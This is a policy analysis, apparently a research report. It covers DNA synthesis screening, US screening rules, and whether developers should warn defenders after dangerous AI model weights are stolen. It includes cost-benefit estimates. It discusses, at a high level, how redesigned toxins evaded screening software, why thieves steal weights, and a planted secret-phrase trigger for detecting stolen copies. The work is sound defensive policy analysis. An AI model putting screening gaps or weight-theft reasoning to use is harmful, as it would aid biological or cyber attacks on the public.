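The conditions for this warning were unusually favourable. The study's 12 authors included James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier, so part of the industry was helping to write the fix rather than hearing about the problem from a stranger. The warning was specific, and recipients could check it by running the sequences through their own software. There were also few software makers to reach, compared with the tens of thousands of website owners in the trials.

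The weakness stayed secret for ten months, more than three times the 90 days that researchers conventionally allow for fixing a software flaw, and suppliers outside the project could not take precautions in the meantime. But attackers would have learned of the weakness from early publication before anyone had a fix, and suppliers could not have written one themselves. Unlike F5's customers, who could have restricted access to their devices at once, most suppliers could only have relied on their customer checks.

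### From fixed software to better screening

Software makers released their fixes before the study appeared, but each supplier still had to install them, and they make no difference at suppliers that do not screen. The Hindustan Times notes that someone has to pay for regular updates and make sure that suppliers use them. An update to an online service may reach all its users overnight, but a company that runs its own copy of the software may keep an old version for years.

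As an invented example, suppose 80 of 100 suppliers screen their orders, 60 of those use a product with a fix, and 50 of those 60 install the fix. The software makers' response would be complete, but only half of the 100 suppliers would screen better than before. Real numbers would have to come from the software makers, which can see the versions their customers run, or from test orders.

A good reason not to publish such results supplier by supplier is that a list of companies that had not updated their screening would show bad actors where to order. One of the 2030 goals in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), by Monrad, Janika and Tessa of the funder Sentinel Bio, is to keep enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which supplier might let an order through. An official tester could publish the overall share that had updated and deal with the rest privately.

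Sentinel Bio also aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to the 80% that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. A determined buyer would not choose a supplier at random, so their chance of reaching one of the other suppliers would be higher than 28%.

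### From advice to purchasing rules

Test orders over the past two decades have shown that screening is uneven. According to Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, the IGSC responded to early test orders by promoting common checks on orders and customers. The federal government issued guidance, then used its research funding as leverage.

| Date | US measure | Whom it binds |
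|---|---|---|
| 2010 | HHS guidance for suppliers | Nobody |
| 2023 | HHS guidance for suppliers, buyers, resellers and makers of benchtop DNA machines | Nobody |
| April 2024 | Framework from the White House science office, OSTP | Federally funded buyers, who must use suppliers that declare they comply |
| November 2026 | National policy, in full force from October 2027 | Federally funded buyers, who must use suppliers on an official list |
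| Not yet passed | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | All suppliers that sell to US customers |

The 2024 framework's condition on buyers was due to apply from 26 April 2025. Nine days later, an executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the part of HHS responsible for emergency preparedness. The replacement took 18 months.

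A stricter screening standard was due on 13 October 2026. It called for suppliers to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on 2 October that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to comply. The White House replaced the whole framework 23 days after the standard was due, so a supplier that had waited might have avoided some work.

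The new policy, published on 5 November, replaces suppliers' own declarations with outside checks. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must use a screener that NIST has verified, check their customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by acting as an adversary. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

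These penalties are much stronger than the yearly report that was the main sanction behind CISA's patching deadlines. But NIST may struggle to do its part. In 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Drew Endy of Stanford University says the agency has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding, and a later administration could revise the policy.

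It also leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Senator Tom Cotton's bill, S. 3741, would close this gap by having the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers (National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Neither it nor a House bill, H.R. 10197, had passed by mid-November. NTI hopes for a combined law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. A California bill, AB 1864, would set similar requirements in the state.

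Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) write in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that the European Union and the United Kingdom have made screening a central part of their biosecurity policy. Hopkins describes the EU and UK efforts as parallel to the American initiative. This does not mean that every European supplier has a legal duty to screen. Zakaria and colleagues add that many suppliers elsewhere, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to do so.

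### Whether warnings, purchasing rules or law made the difference

Screening initially spread without being required by law. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reported in 2024 that no country legally required it, yet companies with most of the world market had already agreed to a common protocol. According to Epstein and colleagues, private organisations took the first steps after researchers made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, which showed that the technology could be misused.

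So the first wave followed what amounted to a general warning. This is a better result than the website trials would suggest, probably because the recipients were different. They were a handful of specialist companies with a shared reputation to protect, and one misused order could have brought strict regulation on all of them. But the evidence shows only that screening came after the warning. There was no comparison group, and some of these companies might have adopted screening anyway as their business grew.

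Gammack calls voluntary screening largely an honor system and says suppliers who skip it may win the order. If he is right, customers don't reward security the way Gal-Or and Ghose's model assumes.

A purchasing rule gives suppliers a financial reason to screen by requiring some customers to buy only from suppliers that do. Suppose a supplier sells $10 million of DNA a year, keeps 20% of that as profit before the cost of screening, and would pay $300,000 a year to screen. If it would lose all its federally funded customers by not screening, it would make more money by screening once those customers accounted for more than 15% of its sales, because $1.5 million in sales brings in $300,000 of profit. A supplier with only private customers would save $300,000 by not screening. NTI likewise concludes that such suppliers have little reason to bear the cost.

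Some suppliers seem to have responded to the 2024 rule. Eurofins Genomics told customers about the purchasing requirement and the stricter standard to come (*US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*). Its sister company, Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, published a formal declaration of compliance and promised to update it if anything changed (*Sequence Screening*). In California, the two public university systems built a dashboard of suppliers that meet the IGSC's criteria, with a tool for requesting declarations (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Key Policies*).

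Blue Heron was already an IGSC member, so its declaration may have changed its paperwork more than its screening. If 50 suppliers signed declarations and 45 of them had already been screening, the rule could have led at most five to start. It might still have made the other 45 more careful, since a false declaration carries legal risks that a promise to an industry group does not.

Researchers could use the new policy to measure the difference by sending harmless test orders, before and after October 2027, to suppliers with many federally funded customers and to similar suppliers with few. If detection improved mainly in the first group, the purchasing rule would be the likely cause. If both groups improved equally, better software might explain it, or suppliers might have begun to screen everyone because one system is easier to run than two.

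Many suppliers now want a law requiring screening. NTI says that major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. In June, researchers and former White House officials signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). Companies that already screen would benefit if their cheaper rivals had to pay for it too, but that doesn't mean they are wrong to support a law. Hopkins lists the risk that the industry will gain too much influence over its own rules.

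### What a supplier could do within days

A supplier can't rewrite screening software in a week, but it already has staff who investigate customers, and they can start doing more checks the day a warning arrives. The supplier could verify every new customer rather than only those whose orders the software flags, lower the threshold at which a person reviews an order, or hold certain kinds of order until the software makers have dealt with the problem.

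Lowering the threshold helps if the software detects a resemblance but treats it as too weak to flag. If it detects none, only the customer checks remain, because they don't depend on the sequence. *Beyond sequence similarity* stresses that these checks are no substitute for screening the sequence. A person with a real university post and bad intentions would pass most of them.

Published accounts of the burden of screening are mostly qualitative. Gammack says that screening is expensive to run, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the new federal policy to give institutions' biosafety officers much more work, so some of the burden falls on buyers. *Beyond sequence similarity* adds that software often flags harmless sequences just because they come from an organism on a regulated list.

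A hypothetical DNA supplier receives 10,000 orders a week, and its software normally flags 1% of them. Each flagged order takes half an hour to review, so the supplier spends 50 hours a week on reviews.

| Measure | Extra staff time per week | Extra orders delayed per week |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold so that the software flags 3% of orders | 100 hours | 200 |
| Verify 500 new customers, at 20 minutes each | 167 hours | 500 |
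| Hold 1% of orders for two weeks | Little | 100 |

At $100 an hour, the lower threshold costs $10,000 a week. The delay could be a bigger problem than the money. If staff can review only 150 of the 300 orders flagged each week, the queue grows by 150 a week, and after a month a newly flagged order waits four weeks. Reviewers under that pressure may start approving orders without checking them properly, which is another form of alert fatigue.

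NIST's test doesn't show how often screening tools raise false alarms on real orders. A tool that misclassified 3% of 10,000 weekly orders would get 300 wrong, but its error rate on the test may not apply to real orders, because the test set presumably contains far more dangerous and borderline sequences than a supplier normally sees. Suppliers could publish the share of orders they flag and the share of flagged orders they refuse without helping attackers.

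The lower threshold would cost $520,000 a year. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone places a dangerous order with this supplier during the year, and the extra reviews raise the chance of stopping it by ten percentage points. The reviews would then have a one in 1,000 chance of preventing harm, so they would be worth their cost only if the harm exceeded $520 million. For comparison, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to the Hindustan Times. A pandemic would cost far more than either figure, though the supplier would bear little of that cost.

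Four weeks of stricter review would cost only $40,000. If a credible warning meant that the risk in those weeks was ten times the usual level, the extra reviews would be worth their cost for any harm above about $52 million. This holds only if the supplier knows when to stop. If the warning is about a software weakness, the supplier can return to normal review once it has installed and tested the fix. A warning that some unnamed attacker has become more capable has no clear end point, and a supplier that stayed on alert indefinitely would soon be paying for a full year of stricter review when the risk was no higher than usual.

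## What notice of a stolen dangerous model would change, and at what cost

Defenders who learned only that someone had stolen a dangerous AI model would not know what to fix or when to stop taking extra care. The developer that warned them could provide some of this information, because it would still have the model and could study what it does.

### What the sender could include

The closest thing to a template for a theft notice is in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024), which proposes an early-warning system for dangerous AI capabilities. Under that proposal, a report on a newly found capability would include the developer's name, the model's identity, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the planned safeguards and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, because rivals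 might try to steal them. A theft notice would also need other information.

| Content | Who could use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Makers of DNA-screening software, governments | It also tells criminals what the model is good for |
| Known misuse | Security teams, hospitals | There may be none yet |
| Likely holder | Anyone judging whether they are a target | Investigators may not know, or may not want to say |
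| Flaws the model can find | Software makers | Publishing a flaw before its patch helps attackers |
| Detection hints | Security teams, cloud companies | The thief can alter the files or keep the model hidden |

The software flaws the stolen model can find are probably the most useful part of a notice. The developer can run its own copy of the model on widely used software and report the flaws it finds to the software's makers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in 2026. The thief may still find other flaws, because two searches with the same model can produce different results.

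It matters who is likely to hold the stolen model, because thieves have different aims. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that he says was written hastily, lists several motives. A thief might want to remove the safeguards, sell the model to another state, or get a model that its developer has not yet released. Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to publish stolen weights, because admitting the theft would harm its diplomatic relations, whereas activists might publish them on principle. A hospital has more to fear from a model that ransomware gangs can download than from a single copy held by a foreign intelligence service, but the single copy may be the greater threat to a defence contractor.

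Detection hints are harder to provide. A cloud company could search its servers for the fingerprint of the stolen files, but any change to a file changes its fingerprint. Banerjee suggests training a model in advance to react to a secret phrase, which the developer could type into a suspicious service to check whether it runs a stolen copy. This would work only on a copy that the thief offers to the public. The phrase would also have to stay out of the notice, or the thief could train the reaction away.

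A notice that a dangerous model had been stolen usually could not include a patch, because the theft does not create a flaw in anything the recipient owns. It might therefore give defenders nothing to install or search for, unlike the warnings about EternalBlue, FireEye and F5.

### An official notice about copied models

The US advisory of 8 September 2026 on distillation, the copying of models through mass queries, is one example of an official notice about AI theft. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists three immediate actions, all for US AI companies: detect abnormal prompts, accounts and networks; subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers; and compare information on suspicious activity with cloud platforms and companies that resell access to models.

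The agencies named six Chinese companies and the models each had targeted, including 18 targeted by Moonshot AI, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They said only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that when companies follow the advice on altering answers, customers they wrongly suspect get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

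Two days later, WaterISAC passed the advisory on to American water utilities. Its analyst noted in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the subject was outside the sector's "usual operational concerns", because the advisory's measures were meant for AI developers. The analyst could suggest only that utilities ask their AI suppliers how they detect account misuse.

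So the warning spread quickly but gave most of the people it reached nothing to do. That was reasonable for distillation, because it goes on for months and developers can interrupt it. Once weights have been stolen, the developer can no longer stop the theft, and the people who can still limit the harm are mostly outside the AI industry. Of the three actions, sharing information with cloud companies applies best to stolen weights, since a thief without enough computing hardware may have to rent it.

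### Whom developers must tell

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. Both laws count the theft of model weights as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the unofficial copy of the California text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York definition in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. These provisions therefore don't require a developer to report a theft before anyone has been hurt, which is when a notice could do the most good.

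In California, the developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. In New York, it will have 72 hours to tell a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

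None of these rules requires the developer to tell software makers, hospitals or DNA suppliers. The two state offices may share reports with other government bodies, but both states exempt the reports from public disclosure. A government official would have to decide to warn outside defenders and would need their addresses, which even Citrix lacked for most of its users.

### Screening

How much the notice helps DNA suppliers depends on what the stolen model can do. If the model helps a novice make a known pathogen, current screening software should recognise most of the dangerous sequences, and suppliers can best respond by checking customers more closely. But if it can design working proteins unlike any known toxin, the software may miss the order, and only the software's makers can fix that.

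O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of the second kind, in which government agencies, researchers and DNA companies develop screening that checks more than a sequence's resemblance to known threats. Biological design tools might also attach a signed certificate to each design, showing what the user asked for. A thief could probably stop a stolen tool from issuing certificates, but suppliers could treat a missing certificate as a reason to ask questions.

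DNA suppliers can tighten customer checks within days, but fixing the screening software takes longer. When Microsoft privately warned about redesigned toxins, the fix took ten months. A developer with its own copy of the stolen model could speed up a fix by generating test sequences.

A notice might lead 5% to 50% of suppliers to review orders more strictly for four weeks, with 20% as a middle assumption. These figures are higher than most results in the website trials because suppliers are specialist companies that already have staff for this work. They should not be much higher, because a notice is unlikely to make a supplier start screening if it doesn't screen at all now.

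### Patching

Most system owners already know about more flaws than they can fix. News of a theft gives them another reason to patch, but no extra staff and no information about which machines to patch first.

In controlled trials, warnings that named a flaw on the recipient's own system raised the repair rate by about two to fifteen percentage points. A notice that names no flaw should do worse than most of those warnings, so a plausible range is 0.5 to 4 points, with a central estimate of 1. Owners could start patching within days, but a company that has left a patch waiting for months usually has a reason, such as an old program that the patch might break.

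Software makers could do more if the developer sent them reports of specific flaws, but they would act slowly. By November 2026, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. A thief who started searching for flaws on the first day would have months to exploit what they found.

### Monitoring

Security teams can search old logs and load new detection rules within hours if someone has written the rules. FireEye could write them because it knew its own tools. An AI model doesn't leave a fixed trace the way those tools did, and an attacker can use it to plan a break-in that relies on stolen passwords and ordinary software. The developer could describe how the model behaved in test attacks, which would help most if the thief hadn't retrained the model much.

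The closest evidence on this kind of information comes from audits of Automated Indicator Sharing, whose users generally said in 2022 that the indicators were not consistently useful. CISA's pre-ransomware notices are a better guide to what to send once misuse has begun, because each one goes to an organisation that seems to be under attack. For a first notice, sent when no misuse is known, an added effect of 0.5 to 10 points seems plausible, with a central estimate of 3. The 10-point figure assumes that the notice comes with rules that work in common security products.

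Cloud companies could monitor the thief instead of the victims. O'Brien and colleagues count these companies as defenders because they can keep records of their customers and refuse to host a model. These measures would not stop a state with its own data centres.

Doctors and laboratories have the least information to act on. A notice that names no disease doesn't tell doctors which patients to test, so it probably has almost no effect on testing. Even when the American veterans' health service asked its own laboratories for particular influenza samples, it received only 26.5% of them.

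### Putting numbers on the notice

Every number in this estimate is an assumption, chosen to show how the answer changes. The hypothetical company from earlier would lose $2 million in an attack, and its usual risk of one is 1% a year. Catching up on overdue patches costs the company $8,000, while loading detection rules and searching old logs costs $1,000. Both kinds of protection last a year. The hypothetical DNA supplier normally has a 1% chance of receiving a dangerous order each year, and four weeks of stricter review cost it $40,000.

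| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk after the theft, compared with usual | 1.1 times | 2 times | 5 times |
| Patching: share of the loss prevented | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Patching: added effect | 0.5 points | 1 point | 4 points |
| Monitoring: share of the loss prevented | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Monitoring: added effect | 0.5 points | 3 points | 10 points |
| Screening: share of dangerous orders that the extra review stops | 5% | 10% | 20% |
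| Screening: harm from a dangerous order | $200 million | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Screening: added effect | 5 points | 20 points | 50 points |

The low figure for harm is roughly the cost of decontaminating postal buildings after the 2001 anthrax letters. The middle figure is the property damage threshold for a catastrophic risk under California's law, and the high figure represents a pandemic.

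In the middle case, the company's risk doubles to 2%. Patching then avoids an expected loss of 2% × 25% × $2 million, or $10,000. After the $8,000 cost, a company that acts gains $2,000. Only one company in 100 acts because of the notice, so the average gain per company warned is $20. The same steps give the other results.

| Average gain for each defender warned | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
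| Patching | −$29 | $20 | $1,680 |
| Monitoring | −$4 | $30 | $1,900 |
| Screening | −$1,600 | $22,800 | $38 million |

Suppose reading the notice also takes each company an hour, worth $100, and sending it to 10,000 companies costs $500,000, or $50 each. In the middle case, patching and monitoring together yield $50 per company against these $150 in costs, so the notice loses about $1 million overall. In the high case it gains about $34 million, although this figure counts some protection twice, because monitoring has less to catch at a company that has patched.

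For companies, the share of the loss that the action prevents makes the biggest difference. Raising only that input from its middle to its high value lifts the average gain from $50 to $330, compared with $290 for the risk and $180 for the added effect. This order depends partly on how wide the assumed ranges are. The added effect only changes how many companies act, so if the action isn't worth its cost, persuading more companies to take it makes the total worse. Of these inputs, the sender has the most influence over the share of the loss prevented, which it can raise by supplying detection rules or naming the patches that matter.

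For the DNA supplier, the size of the harm is the only input whose low value makes the extra review a bad investment when the other inputs are at their middle values. At those middle values, a theft that doubles the risk changes the best choice only for harms between $260 million and $520 million. A very large harm is a poor argument for a notice, because any harm above $520 million justifies stricter review all year, even without a theft. A notice can then help only by prompting suppliers to do what they should have been doing anyway. A lasting rule would do that more reliably, since suppliers bear little of the harm themselves.

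The screening figures also assume a 1% chance of a dangerous order, but there is no good evidence for that number. If the chance were 0.1%, the middle case would become a loss of about $4,900 per supplier warned.

### Costs the estimate leaves out

Much of the work would turn out to be unnecessary. In the middle case, 100 companies patch because of the notice, and about 98 of them would not have been attacked that year anyway. The calculation includes the expense of patching, but not the other work their security teams put off. A team that spends a week on the theft may be late with a patch for a flaw that criminals are already using.

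Alert fatigue could cancel out the notice's benefit. Suppose the notice makes recipients slightly less attentive, so that a later warning about a named flaw raises the share of companies that fix it by nine percentage points instead of ten. Among 10,000 companies, 100 fewer would fix that flaw, offsetting the 100 that caught up on their patches. No one has measured how much a general notice reduces the response to later warnings, but in the Seattle trial, health workers who received more messages remembered fewer of them. A sender unsure whether the theft happened has more reason to wait, because its credibility would be hard to restore after a false alarm of this size.

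A thief would also learn from a public notice that the developer knows about the theft. The thief might then move the model to other computers, making it harder for investigators to follow, or use it quickly before defences improve. O'Brien and colleagues say that defenders can prepare in time only if malicious actors either don't know about a capability or can't get access to it. After a theft, the thief has access, but other attackers may not know about the capability, and they would learn of it from a public notice.

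Some people who learn of the theft from a notice might want to buy the weights. Banerjee suggests that a state might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but doubts they are worth that much. A seller has to convince buyers that the files are real, and a statement from the developer would largely do that. Details of what the model can do would also attract buyers. The sender could leave those details out, but they are what DNA suppliers and software makers most need to know.

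### Preparing before a theft

O'Brien and colleagues propose an early-warning system that would avoid some of these problems by starting before anything goes wrong. Developers and testers who find a dangerous capability would report it privately to a coordinator, preferably in the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to defenders, including government agencies, cloud companies and DNA suppliers. The design borrows from how researchers report software flaws, and O'Brien and colleagues revised it after interviewing 66 experts.

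They estimate that the coordinator would cost about $8 million a year and handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. They also say developers might not report because companies fear leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputation, and because a tester whose model reveals classified information could face criminal penalties.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate how the system might work with a hypothetical developer that finds its unreleased model can break into critical infrastructure. Government agencies then use the model to find and patch the flaws, and when an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect. The patching counts from 2026 suggest that this scenario overestimates how much defenders can patch in a year. It also relies on a head start that a theft would remove. If someone stole the model in the first month, the agencies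 and the thief would be searching for the same flaws at the same time.

The coordinator would still be useful after a theft, because it would already know whom to call and the recipients would recognize it. Defenders who had spent months patching the vulnerabilities the model could find would also have fewer left to fix.

The policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that trying to keep an AI capability from spreading will eventually fail, because the cost of matching it falls rapidly once one developer has reached it. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments and companies to use it to prepare. In cybersecurity, that could mean helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their defences and building the newest models into defensive software.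 In biosecurity, it could mean stricter DNA screening, better disease monitoring, and stocks of masks and other protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that society should adapt because controlling the technology's spread becomes less feasible as more developers can build it.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or the changes too hard to make. A theft would shorten the buffer against one attacker, or against all attackers if the thief published the weights. On this view, a notice would be a request for defenders to bring forward work they had already planned, which is more specific than "be vigilant" but helps only those who have a plan.

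### If open models will soon catch up

The same reasoning leads to the main objection to a stolen-model notice. If models that anyone can download will match the stolen one within months, defenders should prepare for attackers with that capability whether or not a thief already has it. Banerjee similarly argues that frontier weights are worth less to thieves if open models are only a couple of months behind.

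The strength of the objection depends on how soon an open model would give attackers the same capability. In the middle case, patching is worth its cost to the company once its yearly risk exceeds 1.6%. Suppose the risk is 1% until attackers get the capability and 2% afterwards. If an open model will arrive in three months, the company's average risk over the year is 1.75% even without the theft, so it should patch now. The theft raises the average to 2%, which doesn't change the decision. If the open model is nine months away, the average without the theft is only 1.25%, so news of the theft does change what the company should do. The theft changes the decision only when the open model is more than about five months away.

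Toner puts the delay between private models and open equivalents at "months or years", a range that spans that threshold. The delay could be longer for a dangerous biology skill than for general ability if developers remove that skill before releasing a model. Banerjee considers an unreleased model the most valuable to steal, and open models would take longest to match it.

Even a short delay can matter. WannaCry struck about a month after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, so a few months can be enough time for an attack. The objection also describes what defenders should assume, but many don't act on that assumption. A company that wasn't moved to patch by the possibility that attackers might soon have better tools may do so when it hears that an attacker already has them. But the evidence that general news changes behaviour is too weak to rely much on this second reply.

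### Telling only the suppliers

A better reply to the objection is that the sender could privately notify only the makers of widely used software, security products and DNA-screening software. They can use technical details that would be useless to a hospital. Fixing flaws would also be worthwhile even if open models followed in three months, because users of those models couldn't exploit the fixed flaws either.

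The cost would be modest. If the sender spends $300 contacting each of 200 suppliers, and each supplier spends $4,000 testing its products, the total is $860,000. The $300 is about the staff cost of each repair prompted by letter or phone in the 2017 website campaign. At a 2% risk of attack, an automatic update that prevents 1% of a company's expected loss is worth $400 to that company. The notice would pay for itself once such updates reached 2,150 companies, and a large security vendor has many more customers than that.

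Private notice also has drawbacks. A notice sent to 200 recipients will probably leak eventually, and until it does, the sender decides who gets protection first. Small software projects may not have time to handle more reports, as the backlog from Anthropic's search shows. As with Microsoft's patch before WannaCry, owners of unsupported devices would get no help, and customers might not know how urgent an update was.

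Most of these drawbacks grow with time, so the private stage should be short and have an end date. F5 waited 67 days to announce its breach and had patches ready when it did. The developer of a stolen model could not wait until every flaw was fixed, because it would never know whether it had found them all. It could wait for the first set of patches and detection rules, then publish the news with instructions for using them. If the thief released the weights or used the model in an attack before then, secrecy would protect little, and the sender should warn the likely targets that day with whatever fixes were ready.
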